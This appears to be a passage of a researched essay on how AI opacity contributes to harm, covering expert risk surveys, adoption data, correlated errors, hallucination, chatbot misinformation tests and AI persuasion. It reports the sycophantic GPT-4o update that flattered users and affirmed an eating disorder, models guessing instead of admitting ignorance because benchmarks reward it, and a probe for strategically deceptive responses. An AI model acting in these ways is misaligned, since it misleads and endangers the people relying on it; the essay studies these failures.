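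Responsibility is hard to assign when several companies have contributed to a decision. Suppose hiring software rejects a qualified applicant because of bias. The employer licensed the software from a vendor, which built it on another company's general-purpose model. Each can blame the others. One expert in the survey argued that nobody can trace an instance of discrimination to a particular choice of data or training, and that users should therefore bear more responsibility than developers. Most of the panel disagreed, and assigned the greatest responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many parties share responsibility that none really holds it.

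Opacity is only part of this problem, because a legislature could make the employer liable whatever caused the rejection. The applicant would then receive compensation, but the companies still wouldn't know what to correct, and the software might reject the next applicant for the same reason.

### What would remain if researchers understood the model

In each of these cases something besides opacity contributed to the harm. The lawyers didn't check their citations, and the law left room for the employer to blame the vendor. To separate the causes, suppose that researchers fully understood a model and nothing else changed. How much of the harm would remain? "Nothing else" covers the model's abilities and price, its owners and the law. People could still act on what they learned, so developers could repair a flaw and employers could find new uses for the model. The part of the harm that opacity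 accounts for is then:

share due to opacity = (harm now − harm with full understanding) ÷ harm now

Suppose a model gives 1,000 dangerous medical answers a month. If fully understanding the model would let its developers predict and block 600 of them, their lack of understanding accounts for 60% of the harm. The other 400 might remain because the company chose not to block them, since doing so would make the model less useful.

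People can easily blame opacity for a harm that has other causes. One expert in the survey wrote that black boxes had already killed people, citing the crashes of Boeing aircraft as an example. Two of Boeing's 737 Max 8 jets crashed after software acted on false readings from a sensor and pushed their noses down. Engineers had written the rules the software followed and could read them, so none of those deaths resulted from opacity in the sense of a system that even experts can't explain.

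Another expert described a subtler case involving the statistical formulas doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some of these formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups, which makes people in those groups less likely to receive a transplant. This harm occurred even though the formulas are short and public. But because researchers can examine the formulas, they can find the part responsible and replace it. Understanding a system may therefore help people end a harm much sooner, even if it does little to prevent it at first.

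Some harms might be greater if AI systems were fully understood. Amodei points out that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because they can't set firm limits on its errors. If they could, they would use it more widely. That could bring large benefits, but it could also put more jobs at risk and send more money to the companies that own the models.

Shares for different causes can also add up to more than 100%, because the same harm can count toward more than one cause. For example, an invented citation reaches a judge only if the model makes it up and the lawyer fails to check it. Understanding the model might have prevented the harm, and checking the citation would have, so the lawyer is still at fault even if the share for opacity is high.

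Nobody can run this experiment today, but researchers can approximate it by looking at similar harms from systems people do understand, such as the kidney formulas, or at cases where a partial explanation of a model led to a repair.

### What 272 experts expected

Another kind of evidence comes from large surveys of how likely experts think these risks are. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, but for most questions experts rated only the risks they said they knew about.

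For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody took any further AI-specific measures ("business as usual") and once assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, instructed experts to use the most severe.

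The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from false information at 12.8% under business as usual. It put the chance of such harm from power centralization, which includes the concentration of wealth, at 18.0% under business as usual and 11% with practical measures. It also estimated an 11% chance of such harm from inequality and unemployment with practical measures.

Lack of transparency or interpretability, the survey's closest match to opacity, ranked lower. With practical measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five exceeded 10%. Lack of transparency was not one of those five, so its figure was between 5% and 10%. It was also not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. Yet 163 experts claimed expertise in it, more than for any other risk.

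The experts' written comments suggest why the ranking is a poor measure of how much opacity matters. One expert gave it a low score because it had no meaningful effect on society "in itself", and any harm it led to belonged under other risks. Another, whose concerns included models' reliance on shortcuts, named it among the three most worrying risks because it "makes us extremely vulnerable to a broader range of risks". Both treat opacity as acting through other risks, so they disagree partly about where to count the harm. If a hospital's system misdiagnoses patients in a way that nobody foresaw, one expert may count the deaths under unreliable AI and another under lack of transparency. Opacity could therefore score low and still contribute heavily to several risks that score higher.

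The scores for the other risks also need to be read carefully. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. An 11% chance of a loss that size is much less alarming than an 11% chance of social collapse. The survey defined false information as something AI systems spread inadvertently. But one expert justified a high estimate by pointing to scams, and another by pointing to governments that benefit from misleading people, and both problems would remain even if researchers understood every model perfectly.

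An average can also hide deep disagreement. If eight experts out of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 44%, the average is 12.8%, an estimate none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. The 95% confidence intervals are 8.9% to 18.1% for false information and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization, so it is uncertain which of the two has the higher average. These intervals measure how much the average might vary with a different selection of similar experts, not how accurate such experts are.

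The estimates may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried about them, and earlier research found that specialists often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than superforecasters do (people with a record of accurate predictions). Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the team was not saying the outcomes it studied would definitely happen.

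The survey is better evidence of which risks specialists take seriously, and why, than of how often catastrophes will occur. It also doesn't show how much opacity contributes to these risks, because the experts rated each risk separately. A future panel could estimate the chance that false information causes a catastrophe, first with today's models and then with equally capable models that researchers fully understood. The difference between the two estimates would be how much risk the panel thinks opacity adds.

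## How fast are the systems spreading, and why does speed matter?

Nearly one in five working-age people worldwide now uses generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but few of them rely on it for much of their work. The damage from an unforeseen fault in a model grows with how many people use the model, how often they use it and how long the fault goes unnoticed.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15.1% in the first half of 2025. A Chinese news article about the next edition, Ifeng's *微软报告* ("Microsoft report", 2026), gives 18.8% for the second quarter, or about a billion people. Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and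 mix of devices.

The share of working-age adults who use generative AI exceeds 70% in the United Arab Emirates and is 64.3% in Singapore. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranks only 21st, at 33.0%. The estimates are weakest for the poorest countries. Microsoft has too little data on some countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa, so it gives them their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

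AI use reached 28.8% in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South". The gap has widened from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points since the first half of 2025, though use grew by about 25% in both. Microsoft attributes the gap to poor access to electricity, the internet and digital skills, and its figures largely support this. In the North, 70.1% of people have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in the South. Dividing each region's first-quarter user share by its share of people with these skills gives about 39% for the North and 32% for the South, which are much closer together.

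Where people already have phones and internet connections, AI use can rise quickly. In South Korea it rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft thinks one of the main reasons for the surge in Asia is that newer models handle Asian languages better, which would mean that a software update was enough to bring in millions of people.

### Trying AI and relying on it

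The most detailed surveys come from the United States. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 was 28.3%. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked people whether they used generative AI, while Microsoft inferred use from device activity. An estimate of how many people a fault might reach could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

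Measures of work show the difference between trying AI and relying on it. Economists repeat a survey every quarter, and the writer Dror Poleg charts the results. Tom's Hardware reports a separate survey by the polling company Gallup.

| Measure of AI use in the United States | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at all | 50% | Q1 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | nearly 40% | Q2 2026 | Poleg |
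| Employees who use AI at work daily or weekly | 28% | Q1 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% | Q1 2026 | Bick and colleagues |

A saving of 2.2% is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. A year earlier, the average saving was about 39 minutes. Workers estimate these savings themselves, and they may not subtract the time they later spend correcting mistakes.

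AI use at work is also broad but shallow, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. Only 40% of occupations, and less than 3% of job tasks, have at least half of workers using it.

None of these figures measures how often people act on an answer without checking it. A programmer who uses AI all day but tests all the code may rely on it less than someone who asks once a month whether two medicines are safe to take together and then takes them. Company records don't show this either, because the record of a conversation ends before the user decides what to do with the answer. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) classifies what people use Claude for, and its June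 edition added a label for what each conversation produced.

Firms report less AI use than workers do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. These figures aren't comparable with older ones because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

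Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers employed by firms that use it is higher than the share of firms that do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. A survey of executives gives a weighted figure of 78%. Weighting explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%, since it raises the Census Bureau's own figure only to 32%, although the trade publication TechInformed attributes the gap to firms with fewer than 50 employees making up 95% of firms but only 26.6% of employment. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in respondents and question wording. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar puzzle, in which surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, and surveys of firms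 show the opposite.

### The personal computer and the internet at the same age

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Three years after the release of ChatGPT, more than half of working-age Americans used generative AI. About 20% of Americans used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. At work, however, Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer, and St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* repeated that comparison in July 2026.

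The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that comparisons between the spread of AI and that of personal computers ignore cost and hours of use (*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars in the early 1980s, and a family that bought one probably meant to use it. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free and forget about it the next day. This objection weakens the claim that AI is changing people's lives faster than computers did, but it matters less for the spread of faults, because someone who uses a free chatbot once can still get a dangerous answer.

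### A formula for harm before correction

The harm that a fault causes before anyone corrects it is roughly:

harm = users × uses per day × failure rate × loss per failure × days until the fault is found and fixed

The spread of AI raises the first two factors. Opacity can raise the failure rate, the loss per failure and the number of days, because it makes errors harder for developers to foresee, users to spot and testers to find.

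Because the factors multiply, an increase in one can cancel an improvement in another. If the number of users doubles and nothing else changes, people must find and fix faults in half the time to keep the harm constant. According to Microsoft's figures, the share of people using AI rose by about a quarter between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so the time taken to find and fix faults would have to fall by about a fifth. It would have to fall further if people also used AI more often, and less if the systems failed less often.

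### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of a faulty version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, illustrates this arithmetic. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly eager to please. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

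The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the new version before releasing it. The automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Since flattery pleases people, a trial that measured their approval was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions outweighed the favourable results, and it chose to release the model.

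OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but users soon complained. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI has not said how many people the faulty version of GPT‑4o reached. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, mentions 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. That is roughly the upper limit, because not all of them would have used ChatGPT on those days or received an answer from GPT‑4o. The true number may still have exceeded 100 million.

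To illustrate the formula, suppose that 200 million people a day each sent five messages, that one reply in 50,000 encouraged something harmful, and that each such reply caused an average loss of $50. All four numbers are assumptions. The model would have given 20,000 harmful replies a day, or 60,000 over the three days from Friday to Sunday, causing a loss of $3 million. If the fault had lasted 90 days, the model would have given 1.8 million harmful replies, causing a loss of $90 million.

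The fault lasted days rather than months partly because users could recognise it in a single conversation. The imaginary shopping assistant's slight bias towards one manufacturer would be much harder to spot. OpenAI could also reverse the change quickly because GPT-4o ran on computers it controlled. A company that publishes its model's weights can release a corrected version but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

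Opacity was only part of the problem. Nobody could tell from the new weights that the combined changes had made the model sycophantic, and a reliable way to do so might have stopped the release. But OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its testers had noticed that something was off. It could have added a test for sycophancy or delayed the update without understanding the model any better. After the incident, it added such tests and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when other measurements look good.

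The formula leaves out harm that continues after a system is fixed. Someone who stops taking a medicine because a chatbot encouraged it may remain ill long after the developer has fixed the chatbot. The formula also adds up failures as if each were separate, but the same number of failures can do more damage if they all hit the same people.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose a million people who would repay a loan each apply to ten lenders, and every lender wrongly rejects 5% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in 10 trillion. About 40% of applicants get at least one wrongful rejection, but almost certainly all of them can borrow from at least one lender.

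Now suppose all ten lenders use the same model and give it the same information. Each still wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, for the same total of 500,000 wrongful rejections. But now all ten lenders reject the same 50,000 people, who are left unable to get a loan. This is a correlated failure, in which the same error occurs in many places at once because they rely on the same or similar models. An auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would find the same error rate in both cases.

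Using ten different models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose every model wrongly rejects the same 10,000 applicants because their financial records are unusual, and each model also wrongly rejects about 4% of the others at random. The error rate is again 5%, but this small overlap in the models' errors leaves 10,000 people unable to borrow from anyone.

Measurements suggest that real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also shared errors across companies.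 Lenders who switch to a rival developer's best model may therefore gain less independence than they think.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't translate directly into rejected loans, because the only wrong decision a lender can make about a creditworthy applicant is to reject them. The more relevant measure for applicants is how often different models are wrong about the same person. Mistakes in a test's answer key could also explain some of the agreement between accurate models, because two models that both gave the right answer would then appear to share an error.

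Correlated failures can happen in transparent systems too, but opacity makes them harder to find. If ten lenders used one published formula, they would all reject the same people, just as hospitals that share a flawed kidney formula underestimate the needs of the same patients. Anyone can compare two formulas line by line and see what they have in common, but researchers have to test two large neural networks to look for shared errors, and they find only those that their test cases bring out. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct a known fault for everyone at once.

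### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor think societies have more time to deal with such problems than the progress of AI models suggests. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that people have to learn how to use it and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which can take decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they put electricity and the internet in the same category. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.

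In safety-critical work, they argue, adoption is slower still, partly because complex models are hard to understand. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes "predicted" an illness that a doctor was already treating. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious about adopting models they don't understand, which limits the harm those models can do.

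The same two researchers, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, still hold this view, although AI has improved greatly since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. They want institutions to reform rather than wait, and they call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

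Much of the adoption data supports them. After three years of very rapid progress in AI models, American workers save about 2% of their working hours by using AI. Firms are also adopting AI at a pace they can foresee, which gives them at least some time to prepare. TechInformed, citing a paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

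Software development has adopted AI much faster. The monthly number of changes to shared code on GitHub that involved AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI coding tools. The growth rate is high partly because the starting number was small, but 2.3 million changes in a month is still a large number. Programmers can often test immediately whether code works, which may be why they hand over more of their work to AI than doctors do. Banks and hospitals then run that code, so an organisation can come to depend on an AI model's output before it has decided to use AI.

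People can use AI systems privately without waiting for a hospital board or regulator to approve them. A hospital may spend years evaluating a diagnostic system while its patients ask a chatbot about their symptoms. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus for the company. This sensitive use had spread to a great many people before the developer was paying it much attention.

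Slow adoption also gives little protection against a sudden change in a system that people already use. ChatGPT took more than two years to reach 500 million weekly users, but OpenAI gave them a new model in two days. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A factory owner in 1920 could learn an electric motor's faults over many years because the motor stayed the same. People who learn when they can trust a chatbot may have to learn again after the next update, and they may not know it has happened.

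## Does the lack of understanding make false information worse?

The lack of understanding makes accidental falsehoods worse, because developers and users often can't tell which of a model's answers are wrong. It makes less difference to propaganda, because someone who wants a model to change people's minds can measure whether it succeeds without knowing how it works. The two problems overlap because methods that made models more persuasive have also unintentionally made them less accurate.

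### Why models make things up

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in the autumn, so all three answers were hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to both stages of training.

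For the first stage, pretraining, they prove that producing true statements is harder than recognising them. Their proof uses an imaginary test in which half the statements are true and half are false, with the false ones picked at random from a list of N plausible falsehoods. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/N. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the falsehoods. There are N/10 of these, each with a probability above 1/N, so more than 10% of what the model writes will be false. But falsehoods make up only half of the test, so these mistakes affect only 5% of its test answers. The model therefore writes falsehoods at least twice as often as it makes mistakes on the test. The full result also allows for true statements that the model rejects:

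false output ≥ 2 × mistakes on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of falsehoods) − δ

Here δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep this mismatch small. The ratio is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The share of these facts that appears exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much is missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

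The theory simplifies what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, so real models may make more errors than the theory's minimum.

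A program could avoid all these errors by answering from a fixed database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The second stage of training could teach a model similar caution, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance, since even a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points.

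Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 60% sure averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it does better to say "I don't know".

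Penalizing false answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each can reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. On the other 30, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 6 right. Under the usual scoring, the second wins by 76 points to 70 despite giving 24 false answers. With a penalty of 3 points per false answer, the first still scores 70, while the second scores 76 − 72 = 4.

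The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, place much of the blame on tests that the whole industry shares. A company can penalise wrong guesses in its own training whatever the public tests reward, but its model may then look worse in published rankings, which discourages companies from doing so.

### The signal for a familiar name

Statistics can explain why models hallucinate in general, but not why a model answers a particular question it should have declined. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found part of the reason in the study that traced the path from Dallas to Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that favour declining to answer. These are active by default when a user asks a question, but features for familiar names suppress them.

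Michael Jordan's name activated the "known name" features, so the model answered that he played basketball. The name Michael Batkin, which the researchers made up, did not activate them, and the model replied that it didn't know who he was. When the researchers switched the features on artificially, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper he had written.

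This kind of explanation could help developers, because it suggests making refusal depend on whether the model can recall the fact, not only on whether it recognises the name. But Lindsey and colleagues studied a few prompts in one small model from 2024 and did not measure how many of its hallucinations arise this way. An invented court case or a wrong dose of medicine may have a different cause.

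### How often answers about the news are wrong

News is especially difficult for models because events are often more recent than their training data. Many chatbots therefore search the web before answering, which gives them newer facts but also exposes them to unreliable websites.

One of the largest checks of chatbots' answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) from the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. That figure includes problems with sources, which were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers. Major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated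 information, appeared in 20%. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they may have an interest in finding fault, but EBU (2025) also reported some improvement since a BBC study earlier that year.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, runs a harsher test. Its researchers choose false claims that are already spreading online and ask chatbots about them. Some questions are neutral, some assume the claim is true, and some try to get around the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard published results for ten leading chatbots in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and for eleven in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

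In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by groups aligned with them. They asked a neutral question about each story and another that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, including some that repeated a false story and added a warning several paragraphs later.

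| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 2025 | Major accuracy problem in a news answer | 20% |
| NewsGuard | August 2024 | Repeating a false claim | 18% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | Repeating a false claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Repeating a false claim | more than 28% |
| NPR | July 2026 | Failing to debunk a false story clearly | about 25% |

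These rates don't form a trend, because the tests used different questions, chatbots and definitions of failure. The NewsGuard and NPR figures also don't show how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare", which is fair, though people may well ask such questions precisely when a false story is spreading.

The rate at which chatbots repeated false claims in NewsGuard's tests doubled between 2024 and 2025, partly because they stopped refusing to answer. According to The Decoder, chatbots refused to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after their developers had added web search. If every answer they gave either repeated the false claim or debunked it, the share of questions on which they correctly debunked it also rose, from 51% to 65%. But among the questions they answered, the share on which they repeated the false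 claim rose from 26% to 35%, so the extra answers were less reliable than the earlier ones. Tests that reward guessing can't fully explain the increase, because web search also gave the chatbots new falsehoods to repeat.

NPR's results point to the same problem with sources. Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned websites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. NPR also reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. That may partly explain why, in *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), chatbots repeated false claims or gave no answer for more than half of the questions in Russian and Chinese. Publishing a correction doesn't always help. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got false answers from several models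 both before and after it had written about the claims.

A fair comparison should also include what people would use instead. In NPR's test, chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the ordinary links. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see fewer falsehoods about such stories, even if the chatbot is wrong a quarter of the time.

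### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

If a model's internal activity differs when it is guessing, a detector could warn users about those guesses. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that internal activity carries signals about accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small network to classify statements as true or false from the activity they caused in a larger model. The network was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the larger model, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the statements were true.

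Such detectors can learn something other than truth, such as whether a sentence sounds familiar. A detector that has learned this may do well on one set of statements and badly on the next. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that such detectors could fail even on simple negations of statements they had handled well.

Newer detectors work on longer answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. Given one invented item and one genuine item from Llama-3.3-70B, their detector would pick out the invented one 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. A method that compares several answers to the same question, which takes more computation, would do so 71% of the time.

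Even an imperfect detector of false statements could greatly reduce the checking needed to find errors. Suppose 50 statements in 1,000 are false, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones. It flags 45 false statements and 95 true ones. A user who checks only those 140 finds 45 errors, while checking 140 statements at random would find 7 on average. But the detector misses 5 errors, and the user may now trust the statements without a warning more.

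Users also have to understand the warnings. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people, some of whom saw sources or a measure of the AI's confidence beside its answer. Both influenced people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In interviews and a survey, people interpreted "confidence" in quite different ways. Even a good detector's score might therefore mislead people unless developers explain how to use it.

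A detector of this kind measures the model's internal activity and doesn't check its claims against the facts. It can catch a guess if guessing detectably changes that activity. But if the training data repeated a myth thousands of times, the activity may look much the same as it does for a fact. The same problem arises when a chatbot accurately summarises a false news report it found online.

A false answer may be easier to catch when the model has information that contradicts it. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025) describes a detector that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in tests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers had set up or chosen the test situations, and they concluded that the detector was not yet a reliable defence. A propagandist who runs a model privately would also have no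 reason to install such a detector.

### Persuasion without understanding

Propagandists do not need to understand a model to make it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*. Each person discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

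Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 points for models told to provide facts and evidence. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than 1 point, although many people had feared that personalised propaganda would be especially effective.

The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and the second model picked one, so nobody had to know why the chosen replies worked. This method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of an August 2024 version of the far larger GPT-4o.

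But the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims with the help of a model that could search the web, and compared a sample of the ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

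False claims were probably a by-product of this success and not its cause. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on how many claims a model made, true or false. Opacity matters to deliberate persuasion here because a charity that asked a model for factual arguments could spread falsehoods and not find out unless it checked the arguments.

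### Champion debaters and charity collectors

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier models were more persuasive than ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The debaters helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more.

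Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much opinion shifted, whether or not the claims were accurate.

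Listeners' impressions gave them little protection against false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match). Inaccurate claims also gave listeners as strong a sense of having learned something as accurate ones did. Checking dozens of claims in a 14-minute conversation is hardly practical either.

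AI could also get people to act. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

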